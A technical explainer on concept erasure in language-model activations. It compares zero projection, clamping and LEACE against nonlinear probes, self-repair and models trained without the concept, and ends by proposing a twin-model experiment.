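A model can write fluent text after an edit while its activations still contain the concept. Edits along δ equalise the class means, which hides the concept only from linear classifiers. The two class distributions can still differ in shape, a classifier stacked on the edited activations can still predict the concept, and later layers can compute it again. The choice between zero, a baseline and LEACE affects recoverability less than coherence, but it still matters in some cases.

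### Equal means and unequal spread

In a variant of the worked example, the second entry, x₂, still averages 2 in both classes but has a standard deviation of 1 without the concept and 3 with it. After zero projection or clamping, only x₂ varies. Because its class means are equal, the concept is linearly guarded. But a quadratic probe can use (x₂ − 2)², which averages 1 without the concept and 9 with it. If x₂ is normally distributed in each class and the classes are equally common, predicting "present" whenever x₂ is more than 1.57 away from 2 is right 74% of the time.

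Two neurons in a later layer are also enough to recover the concept. Their outputs, max(0, x₂ − 2) and max(0, 2 − x₂), add up to the distance of x₂ from 2, which averages 0.8 without the concept and 2.4 with it, so the next layer can extract the concept linearly from the sum.

Zero projection, clamping and LEACE all leave x₂ unchanged, so a retrained nonlinear probe can find this trace after any of them.

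The result is different for a frozen network, because LEACE predicts the first entry from the second. Suppose the slope of 0.5 between the entries holds within each class. LEACE then sets the first entry to 7 + 0.5x₂, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 without the concept and 1.5 with it. The neuron max(0, x₁ − 9) is positive on about 2% of inputs without the concept and 25% of inputs with it. The same neuron always outputs 0 after zero projection or after clamping to 6 or 8. LEACE can therefore copy a difference in spread onto the direction that later neurons use to detect the concept.

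Normalisation creates a similar problem for clamping. RMSNorm divides by the activation's size, which depends on x₂. If the first entry is clamped to 6, its normalised value is 1.34 when x₂ is 2 but 1.09 when x₂ is 5. Its average is about 1.33 without the concept and 1.25 with it, so the class means differ again. After zero projection, the first entry stays at 0 whatever the activation's size, which is a small advantage over clamping. But normalisation also rescales the second entry, where the concept can reappear after any of these edits. Editing just after normalisation, as the concept-scrubbing experiment did, avoids the problem at that layer.

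### Quadratic erasure

Equal class means are the first in a series of conditions. Quirke and Belrose prove that if the classes agree on every moment up to order N, no polynomial classifier of degree N can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. Moments are averages of products of a vector's entries, so the condition for quadratic classifiers is equal means and equal covariance matrices.

QLEACE meets this condition with the smallest possible mean squared change. It moves every class to the dataset mean and gives them all the same covariance matrix S, which solves

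S = Σⱼ pⱼ (S^(1/2) Σⱼ S^(1/2))^(1/2)

The first Σⱼ sums over classes, the second is the covariance matrix of class j, and pⱼ is the share of inputs in that class. For a single entry, the common standard deviation is the average of the class standard deviations. In the example it is 2, so the edit doubles each deviation of x₂ from its mean when the concept is absent and shrinks it by a third when the concept is present. Afterwards (x₂ − 2)² averages 4 in both classes. Classes that are not bell-shaped could still differ in skewness or a higher moment.

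This edit needs the label of every input, so it can add traces of the label, as oracle LEACE can. An affine edit that ignores labels cannot equalise the two standard deviations here without destroying x₂. Once the first entry no longer varies, such an edit can only shift x₂ and multiply it by a constant, so the standard deviations keep their ratio of 1 to 3 unless that constant is zero.

Quirke and Belrose also tried an approximate version that ignores labels. It repeatedly projects out the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average. This cannot add label information, but it leaves some quadratic information behind and makes the edited images harder to recognise. They conclude that known quadratic methods are unreliable. They trained their networks on edited images, so their results are weak evidence about frozen language models.

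### What nonlinear probes find in language models

The best evidence for language models comes from Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar's *MANCE* (2026). They erased one of three concepts at a time from the middle-layer activations of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, then trained a small neural network to recover it. The concepts were sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender, and whether a response was safe. Each of the 39 combinations of model and concept also had a control concept that the edit was meant to preserve, such as profession when erasing gender.

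The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the new probe was than always guessing the most common class. It includes only edits that lowered accuracy on the control concept by at most 3 points, so the number of combinations varies.

| Method | Mean excess accuracy | Combinations at chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| LEACE, then covariance matching | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
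| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

Covariance matching, which here means projecting out the two directions in which the class covariances differ most, roughly halved the excess when applied after LEACE. Much of what LEACE left was therefore probably a difference in spread along a few directions. The excess also varied between concepts, which the averages don't show. Avitan and colleagues report that linear methods had already dealt with sycophancy. If sycophancy contributed almost nothing to the average, the excess after LEACE for gender and safety averaged about 28 points.

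Some of the leftover information may be linear. The erasers had 7,200 training examples in spaces of up to 5,376 dimensions, so the means and covariances LEACE used may have been inaccurate for new text. A linear probe on the same test activations would show how much of the excess comes from this.

MANCE++ starts with LEACE and covariance matching. It then trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation to make the concept harder for that probe to detect, training a new probe every eight rounds. To keep the activation ordinary, each step stays within the directions in which nearby natural activations vary and covers only a fraction of the distance to those neighbours.

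A version without the restriction to natural directions left 9.8 points of excess and met the 3-point limit in only 30 combinations. Avitan and colleagues credit the restriction for the difference, but the comparison may exaggerate its value. In MANCE, each step is

x' = x − λ(ûᵀx)û

where û is the direction of the step. A λ of 1 is zero projection along û. MANCE limits the distance moved, so λ is large only when the component ûᵀx is small. The unrestricted version used the average value of λ, 29.31, for every input. If it applied this value in the same formula, inputs with a large component would have moved far past zero. Matching the distance moved would be a fairer test.

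The *MANCE* experiments measured only what retrained probes could recover from the edited activations. They did not test how the remaining frozen layers of each model would respond to those activations.

Language-model agents may also be able to design better erasers. d_model, a group that trains such agents to research model internals, asked them to invent erasure algorithms under the same experimental constraints as existing methods. The group claims that one of these algorithms can beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally targeted edits. Its short announcement gives no accuracy figures and does not describe the algorithms. The claim is plausible because *MANCE* reports the same kind of improvement with a published method, but the announcement alone is weak evidence.

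A reader's comment on that announcement bears more directly on frozen networks. The commenter removed the difference in means between two protein structures, helices and strands, from ESM-2, a protein language model. A further edit inspired by QLEACE lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acid by 2%. The commenter took this as a sign that the model uses the shape of the classes, but the drop might also be a side effect of reshaping the activations. A random change of the same size to the covariance would be a useful control.

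### The claim that nonlinear erasure is impossible

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that it is impossible to perfectly erase a nonlinearly encoded concept without losing the other information in the activation. Their theorem assumes that activations have finite variance and that the concept is a category statistically dependent on them. They claim that, of all functions of the activation whose output is independent of the concept, the one with the smallest mean squared change replaces every activation with the dataset mean, which would erase all the other information too.

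The original worked example contradicts this. Replacing every activation with (8, 2) gives a mean squared change of 6, the sum of the two entries' variances. Clamping the first entry to 8 gives a mean squared change of 5 and leaves the second entry, x₂, unchanged. If both classes follow bell curves, x₂ has the same distribution in each, so the edited activation is independent of the concept.

The proof wrongly assumes that an edited activation independent of the concept must be constant within each class. Independence requires only that the activation have the same distribution in every class, and x₂ still varies within both classes. The proof therefore omits a term that measures how much of the original variation the edit preserves. In the example this term is 1 and is subtracted twice, so the true damage is 1 + 6 − 2 = 5 rather than the 7 that the proof would give.

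Yang and colleagues also wrongly describe the condition for linear guardedness, zero covariance with the concept, as if it guaranteed independence. The example with unequal spread has zero covariance without independence. They make a sounder practical observation that linear erasure can miss part of the concept when the boundary between two kinds of prompt is curved.

Perfect erasure is possible under some conditions, but when other information depends on the concept, it has to remove some of that information too. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information an edit can keep while erasing the concept perfectly, and gives a function that guarantees perfect erasure. The guarantee requires activations to come from a finite set of possible values with known probabilities, and those probabilities can be hard to estimate from limited data.

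### Classifiers stacked on guarded activations

Suppose a researcher edits activations so that a linear classifier cannot predict gender from them, then trains a second linear classifier on them to predict something else. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that whether the second classifier's predictions can reveal gender depends on how many classes it can choose from.

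If no linear classifier can predict gender from the edited representation, then under certain conditions the yes-or-no answer of a second linear classifier provably cannot help predict it either. The second classifier answers by comparing a linear score with a threshold, so predicting gender from its answer amounts to predicting gender from the same score and threshold, which a linear classifier could have done directly.

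The proof covers classifiers that can express only two levels of confidence, and it requires the activations to be guarded against such classifiers. Equal class means do not ensure this. In an earlier example, a linear score averaged 0 in both classes, yet a threshold of 0.5 classified 95% of inputs correctly. A yes-or-no classifier using that threshold would reveal the concept even though the activations satisfy LEACE's condition.

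When a classifier has more than two possible answers, its predictions can reveal the concept completely. Suppose the concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with all four points equally common. Both class means are (0, 0), so a linear classifier trained to detect the concept cannot do so. A classifier trained to name the quadrant can use the four weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). At (1, 1) its scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so it picks the first quadrant. Each score is a linear function of the activation and therefore has the same average in both classes. But picking the highest score is not a linear operation, and the quadrant determines whether the concept is present.

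A language model's output layer chooses among thousands of tokens in the same way. Its scores cannot recover a linearly erased concept because they are linear, but the token it selects can still reveal the concept. Earlier work, including amnesic probing, assumed that the layer's linearity ruled out recovery altogether. However, Ravfogel and colleagues designed their classifier to reveal the concept. An output layer trained to predict words does so only if the boundaries between its preferred tokens happen to align with the concept, and the theorem does not establish how often that happens.

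If the researcher retrains the second classifier, zero projection, clamping and LEACE all leave it the same information. If the classifier is frozen, the choice of constant can make the results misleading. A badly placed value might push every input into the same decision region, so that the classifier always gives the same answer and reveals nothing about the concept. The most damaging edit could therefore appear to erase the concept best. When Gemma-2-9B repeated itself after zero projection, its output probably revealed less about the prompt, but this did not make it a model that lacked the concept. A test for leakage therefore needs to report coherence as well.

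### Features that vary with the concept

Projecting out a probe's direction can damage features other than the concept's own, and may still leave part of the concept in place. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that this happens because a probe tends to use features that merely correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

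Edits along δ have the same problem, as a small example shows. Let a be 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and let b be another feature that is also either 1 or −1. The two classes are equally common, and b equals a on 90% of inputs. The difference in means is δ = (2, 1.6), which has a component along b even though a alone identifies the concept.

| Original (a, b) | Share of inputs | After zero projection | After LEACE |
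|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 45% | (−0.10, 0.12) | (0, 0.2) |
| (1, −1) | 5% | (0.88, −1.10) | (0, −1.8) |
| (−1, 1) | 5% | (−0.88, 1.10) | (0, 1.8) |
| (−1, −1) | 45% | (0.10, −0.12) | (0, −0.2) |

Both edits prevent a linear probe from recovering the concept. They also shrink b, the correlated feature, to between 12% and 20% of its original size on nine inputs in ten, so a frozen layer that uses b would receive a much weaker signal. But the four original inputs still have four different edited values, so a nonlinear probe can recover the concept every time.

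The vector w that LEACE uses to read the concept depends only on a in this example, so a better probe would not solve the problem. The edit has to change b to achieve guardedness, because if it only set a to 0, a linear classifier could still predict the concept with 90% accuracy. Changing the baseline would not solve the problem either. Clamping to the dataset mean is the same as zero projection here, since both features average zero, and clamping to the concept-absent mean only adds a constant.

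If b is itself a useful feature, such as an occupation that more women than men have, a drop in performance after the edit may come from the loss of b. Comparing the drop on inputs where a and b agree with the drop on inputs where they disagree could help separate the effect of losing b from that of losing a.

### Later layers that rebuild the concept

Later layers can compute the concept again even after perfect erasure at one layer. If the edit covers only one token position, attention can copy the concept from another. Even if it covers every position, later layers can use nonlinear traces of the concept, or differences that cancel out in the pooled data used to fit the eraser. For example, the concept might raise one entry of the activation vector by 1 at commas and lower it by 1 at full stops. If the two are equally common, the entry's pooled mean is the same with and without the concept,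 so the eraser doesn't remove the difference, and a later layer that can tell commas from full stops can still use it.

Probes have found a concept again after its removal, in later layers of BERT and within one attention sub-layer of an astronomy model. In a related phenomenon, self-repair, one part of a network compensates for the removal of another. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a model that has one input, u. The first component writes x = u, the second adds f(x, u), and the output is y = x + f(x, u).

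Suppose one component outputs x, a second component adds to it, and setting x to 0 leaves the total output unchanged. One explanation is self-repair, in which the second component adds nothing when x equals u but adds u when x is 0, so the output is u with or without the edit. Another is that the second component always adds −x, so the output is 0 with or without the edit. According to *The Hydra Effect*, both circuits are surprisingly good models of what happens in real language models. An unchanged output could therefore mean that the model rebuilt the concept after the edit or that it was already cancelling that signal before it.

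This repair rule restores the output exactly only when the replacement value is zero. If u is 10 and the researcher clamps x to 6, the second component adds 10 and the output becomes 16 instead of 10. A component that added u − x would restore the output for any constant. Whether clamping causes more or less repair than zero projection therefore depends on the rule the network has learned. Repeating a self-repair experiment with both zero and a nonzero constant would show which rule better describes the network.

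Recomputation is also why concept scrubbing has to fit its erasers in order. In the example with unequal spread, if the next layer writes the distance of x₂ from 2 into a third entry, the difference in means at that layer is (4, 0, 1.6) in the unedited model. It becomes (0, 0, 1.6) after an edit at the first layer equalises the means there.

An eraser fitted on the unedited model moves activations along (4, 0, 1.6), so it cannot cancel a gap that lies only in the third entry. Zero projection along this outdated direction leaves a gap 93% as large as before. An eraser fitted after the first edit uses the direction (0, 0, 1.6) and removes the gap. The same applies to clamping and LEACE, because both move activations along δ.

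Projecting out the single direction (1, 0, 0) at every layer, or editing the weights so that nothing writes along it, would not change the gap in the third entry.

The constant chosen at one layer can affect what the next eraser has to remove. If setting the concept's component to zero activates neurons that are normally silent, they may add new differences between the classes. Changing the constant later means refitting every eraser after it. Clamping also requires measuring each layer's baseline with the earlier edits in place. Even then, each eraser works only at the point where it is applied, and neurons inside the next block can still use a nonlinear trace of the concept before the following eraser can remove what they write.

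## Comparison with models that never learned the concept

Even if erasers at every layer kept the concept out of the activations, the edited model would still have weights that it learned while the concept was available. Testing whether an edit reproduces a model without the concept requires a twin, a second network with the same architecture and training procedure that never learned the concept. The twin's later layers would have learned to use other cues, whereas the edited model's later layers are still tuned to use the missing signal.

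### Cues that the edited model never learned to use

The earlier example with two correlated features, a and b, shows how large this difference can be. Suppose a is 1 when a restaurant review describes good service and −1 when it describes bad service, and b is defined the same way for the food. The two agree in 90% of reviews. The next layer predicts whether the reviewer gives a high rating (1) or a low one (−1), and the rating always matches the service.

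A layer trained on both features learns to output a and ignore b. A twin that cannot detect service learns to output 0.8b, the best least-squares prediction from the food alone, and gets the sign right in 90% of reviews. The table compares the twin with the original layer, which stays frozen while the edits move its input along δ.

| Review (a, b) | Share | Unedited | Zero projection | Clamping to the concept-absent mean | LEACE | Twin |
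|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 45% | 1 | −0.10 | −1.10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, −1) | 5% | 1 | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.8 |
| (−1, 1) | 5% | −1 | −0.88 | −1.88 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (−1, −1) | 45% | −1 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.8 |

The mean squared difference from the twin is 0.64 for LEACE, 1.01 for zero projection and 2.01 for clamping. It is only 0.36 for the unedited model, because service and food usually lead to the same prediction.

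An edit that reproduced the twin's outputs would have to replace a with 0.8b and leave b unchanged. That would violate linear guardedness, because both entries would still predict the service. When another feature predicts the concept, an edit cannot both hide the concept and imitate a model that never learned it. If the food were unrelated to the service, the twin would output 0 on every review, and so would the frozen layer after LEACE or zero projection.

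The result also depends on how the twin came to lack the concept. The table uses a blind twin, which was trained on ratings for both good and bad service but could not tell which was which. A filtered twin, trained only on reviews with bad service, would learn only from low ratings and always output −1. The mean squared difference from the filtered twin is 0.09 for clamping, 1 for LEACE and 1.09 for zero projection. Clamping to the concept-absent mean is therefore the best of the three methods for imitating the filtered twin, although it is the worst for imitating the blind twin.

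### Training BERT to forget a concept

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, built something close to a blind twin. They continued training BERT on its usual language tasks and added two classifiers. One tried to detect the concept to be removed, such as gender, and the other a concept to be kept, such as race. The loss for BERT was

L = L_language + L_keep − λL_remove

The minus sign trains BERT to make the first classifier fail, while that classifier keeps learning to detect the concept. The constant λ sets the weight of this adversarial term. The researchers then trained a new classifier on BERT's new representations to predict people's moods from short sentences, and compared its predictions with those of a classifier trained on the original BERT.

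They estimated a concept's effect by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and averaging over sentences. They measured the true effect by changing the names and pronouns in each sentence and seeing how much the original classifier's predictions changed. They also made the same estimate with iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

| Concept | Correlation with mood in the data | True effect | Adversarial training | INLP |
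|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | None | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

INLP's estimate for race in the uncorrelated data is about 40 times the true effect, so most of the change must have come from something other than race. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP also removed information about the concepts they wanted to keep. They used INLP's default classification algorithm, so some of the difference may come from comparing two kinds of classifier.

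The close match for adversarial training is weaker evidence than it appears, because the true effect compares a model's predictions on two versions of a sentence, while the estimate compares the original model with a version trained to forget the concept. Suppose there are two moods, and the original classifier gives the first a probability of 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men. Swapping the gender changes the two mood probabilities by a total of 0.4. A classifier that gave each mood 0.5 regardless of gender would differ from the original by a total of only 0.2 on each sentence. If men and women are equally common and the gender-blind prediction lies between the two original ones, the estimate should be half the true effect. For gender in the uncorrelated data, that would be 0.043, so the measured 0.125 probably includes other changes from the extra training.

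The match is more convincing for adjectives in product and film reviews, where the researchers measured the true effect by deleting the adjectives. In the balanced data, the true effect was 0.397 and the estimate was 0.385. This comparison tests the first reading of "never represented", in which the model should behave as if the input had lacked the concept.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the third reading, a model that never learned the concept. They trained mood classifiers on data in which gender was strongly correlated with mood, then tested them on balanced data. The classifier that used the original BERT was right 92.4% of the time, and the one that used the BERT trained to forget gender was right 97.1% of the time, apparently because it had learned to rely on better cues. However, only the classifier had never used gender, since BERT itself had learned about it before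 being trained to forget it.

### Projection compared with rewritten reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) tested the first reading on a larger scale, using 2,299 restaurant reviews that crowdworkers rewrote. Each rewrite changed or removed the reviewer's opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and left everything else the same. The dataset has 15,089 texts in total. The researchers trained models to predict star ratings and recorded how much the models' outputs changed between two versions of a review. They then tested how well various methods could predict that change without seeing the rewritten version.

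One simple baseline uses the model's output on a different real review that has the same combination of opinions as the rewritten one. Another takes the difference between two random sets of probabilities. The table compares these baselines with INLP and adversarial training on the five-star task. It gives one error for the direction of the predicted change alone and another for its size alone, and lower is better for both.

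| Method | BERT, direction | BERT, size | RoBERTa, direction | RoBERTa, size | GPT-2, direction | GPT-2, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Matching review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial training | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, INLP predicted the direction of the change slightly better than a matching review did, but for GPT-2 it did no better than chance. Its estimates of the size of the change were worse than random guesses for all three models. Overall, using a matching review predicted the models' behaviour better than removing the concept from their representations.

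Some of the size error arises because INLP and adversarial training can only remove an opinion, while about 39% of the edited pairs in the dataset switch between a negative opinion and a positive one. Switching the opinion of the food from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, while hiding a negative opinion raised it by 1.00. Even a perfect removal method would therefore predict only about half of the change on a switched pair. Scoring the methods only on pairs that hide an opinion would be fairer.

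The results also can't be used to tell whether zero is a bad constant, because Abraham and colleagues trained a new classifier on the representations after INLP. INLP's errors are more likely to come from lost information, changes to correlated features or differences between training runs.

### Successors to the restaurant reviews

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses the rewritten reviews to train a second model to imitate a black-box model's outputs on both the original texts and approximate counterfactuals. This proxy learns to predict how the black-box model would respond if an aspect of the review were different, which is what an edit should show under the first reading. The proxy has to represent the concept to predict the effect of changing it, so it isn't a model without the concept.

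*LIBERTy* replaces human rewriting with a fully specified process for generating text. In its medical dataset, a disease determines a person's symptoms, and GPT-4o writes a forum post from the symptoms, a short description of the writer and a template taken from a real post. To change a symptom, the researchers set its new value, update any symptoms that depend on it and have GPT-4o write the post again with the same description and template. They then measure how much a classifier's predictions actually change and compare this with each method's estimate.

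LEACE had an average error of 0.65, where 0 is perfect. Searching for a post with the same predicted symptoms gave 0.48, and searching with an encoder trained to predict the disease gave 0.36. LEACE correctly ordered the effects of two changes 46% of the time, compared with 69% and 75% for the two search methods and about 50% for random guessing. The averages are not quite comparable, because LEACE needs access to activations and so could not be applied to GPT-4o. LEACE did better at ranking symptoms by overall importance. For one classifier, DeBERTa, its top three included two of the three symptoms that mattered most.

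Correlations between symptoms may partly explain the poor result. If a disease often causes both headaches and dizziness, erasing headaches along δ also weakens the signal for dizziness, whereas rewriting a post can remove the headaches and keep the dizziness. The target may matter too. Standard LEACE leaves the symptom partly present in every post, so the concept-absent mean would be a better target for this test. *LIBERTy* does not report results for that version of LEACE, zero projection or clamping.

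### Projecting directions out during training

Later layers can adapt to an edit if it is in place while they learn. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects chosen directions out of the activations during fine-tuning. In the restaurant example, removing only *a* during training would make the next layer learn 0.8*b*, as the blind twin does. If the edit stays in place after training, the constant matters much less than in a frozen network, because the layers have adjusted their biases to it.

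The constant matters more if the researcher switches the edit off after training. If a linear layer takes the edited activation x' as input, each step of gradient descent changes its weights by a multiple of x'. After zero projection, x' has no component along r, so training cannot change how strongly the layer responds to r. With a baseline c, the component of x' along r is always c, so the layer's weight on r changes as if it were part of the bias. Once the edit is off, that weight multiplies the real component instead of c, and the layer's output shifts in ways that training never corrected.

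Zero therefore has an advantage during fine-tuning that it lacks in a frozen network, because it prevents the training from teaching the layer a new use for r. This may not hold if the training also shrinks all weights, as many training recipes do. But zero also preserves any use of r that the layer learned earlier. Because a model fine-tuned this way may already have known the concept, it is more naturally compared with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, and it cannot replace a twin that never learned the concept.

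### Removing the concept from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares language models trained with and without documents about one broad field of knowledge, hazardous areas of biology. The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch. The stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase and removed 4.96% of them. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than once.

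On questions where the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their general knowledge and reasoning showed no apparent decline. In the original multiple-choice version of the test, always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, and the researchers had trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Accuracy can also mislead in any comparison with a model that never learned the concept, because two models can score similarly for different reasons.

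O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains small additions to a finished model so that its activations on the unwanted subject become perpendicular to the original ones. Both methods lowered scores on the subject. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use the passage even though they had not learned the facts, as the third reading allows. The circuit-broken models performed poorly even with the passage. This is closer to the second reading, in which later layers cannot use the information even when it is in the input.

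Projecting a direction out at every token would probably resemble circuit breaking in this respect, because it affects information from the prompt as well as from training. The edited model could therefore match its twin trained on filtered data when questions come without a passage, but differ from it when a passage is included.

Further training on unrelated text left the filtered models' scores on the subject unchanged, but the circuit-broken models regained much of the knowledge they had seemed to lack. This is good evidence that the circuit-broken models still held that knowledge. None of these comparisons involved zero projection, clamping or LEACE, and a whole field of biology is unlikely to lie along one direction. However, the researchers have released their models, so others could apply each of the three edits to the unfiltered model and measure how closely the result matches the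 filtered one.

### An experiment with twin models

No published study appears to compare models edited with zero projection, clamping and LEACE against an otherwise identical model trained without the concept. Small language models would be enough for a first experiment, and an invented concept would let the researcher control what each model learns.

Suppose every training document begins with a date that puts either the day or the month first. Later sentences use "large" if the day comes first and "big" if the month does. The concept is the link between date format and word choice. The topic could provide a substitute cue if 90% of the day-first documents were about weather and 90% of the month-first documents were about sport. In a second version of the corpus, the topic would be unrelated to the date format.

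For each version, the researcher would train three kinds of model, using the same architecture and amount of text:

- The full model sees the documents as described.
- The blind twin sees the same documents with the date formats shuffled at random, so the format no longer predicts the word.
- The filtered twin sees only month-first documents, with extra ones to replace those removed.

Shuffling leaves both date formats in the blind twin's training data. The filtered twin is trained without any day-first dates, so its response to one may partly reflect the unfamiliar format. Adding some day-first documents that contain neither "large" nor "big" to its training data would solve this. Each kind of model also needs several training runs with different random starting weights, because even two ordinary runs produce models with somewhat different predictions.

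All the edits would act on the full model at the same layer and token positions, with directions and baselines fitted on the same text. They should include zero projection, clamping to the dataset mean and to the concept-absent mean, and LEACE with its usual target and with the concept-absent one. Repeating the test at two layers, one where the concept-absent mean is near zero and one where it is far from zero, would show when the choice of constant matters.

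The comparison has to use the models' outputs, not their activations. Let D be the average divergence between two models' next-token probabilities on the same text. A suitable score is

S = [D(edited, twin) − D(twin, twin′)] / [D(unedited, twin) − D(twin, twin′)]

where twin′ is a second run of the same kind of twin. A score of 0 means that the edited model is as close to the twin as another twin would be, and a score of 1 means that the edit achieved nothing. Scores above 1 are possible. In the restaurant example, using squared differences and ignoring variation between runs, LEACE scores 1.78 against the blind twin, and clamping to the concept-absent mean scores 0.04 against the filtered one.

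The researcher should calculate D separately for day-first and month-first documents. On month-first documents, the full model and the filtered twin should make nearly the same predictions even before the edit, which would make S unstable, so it is better to report D itself. Any increase in D after the edit is a side effect, and zero projection should cause a larger increase than clamping to the concept-absent mean when that mean is far from zero. On day-first documents, clamping should bring the model closer to the filtered twin by making it predict "big". LEACE and the dataset mean should bring it closer to the blind twin when the topic doesn't indicate the right word, since that twin can only split its probability between the two words.

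The comparison should cover all tokens, not only "large" and "big". The Pythia models that scored worse than a word-frequency baseline after scrubbing would fail this test.

Finally, the researcher could leave each edit in place and retrain only the later layers on the blind twin's data. If the edited model then matched the blind twin, most of the original gap came from frozen weights that had been trained with the signal present. If a gap remained, the edit had probably removed information that the twin uses, or the earlier layers had developed differently because the original training data contained the concept. Retraining should also reduce any effect of self-repair, because the signal predicts nothing in the new data and rebuilding it would no longer improve the model's predictions.
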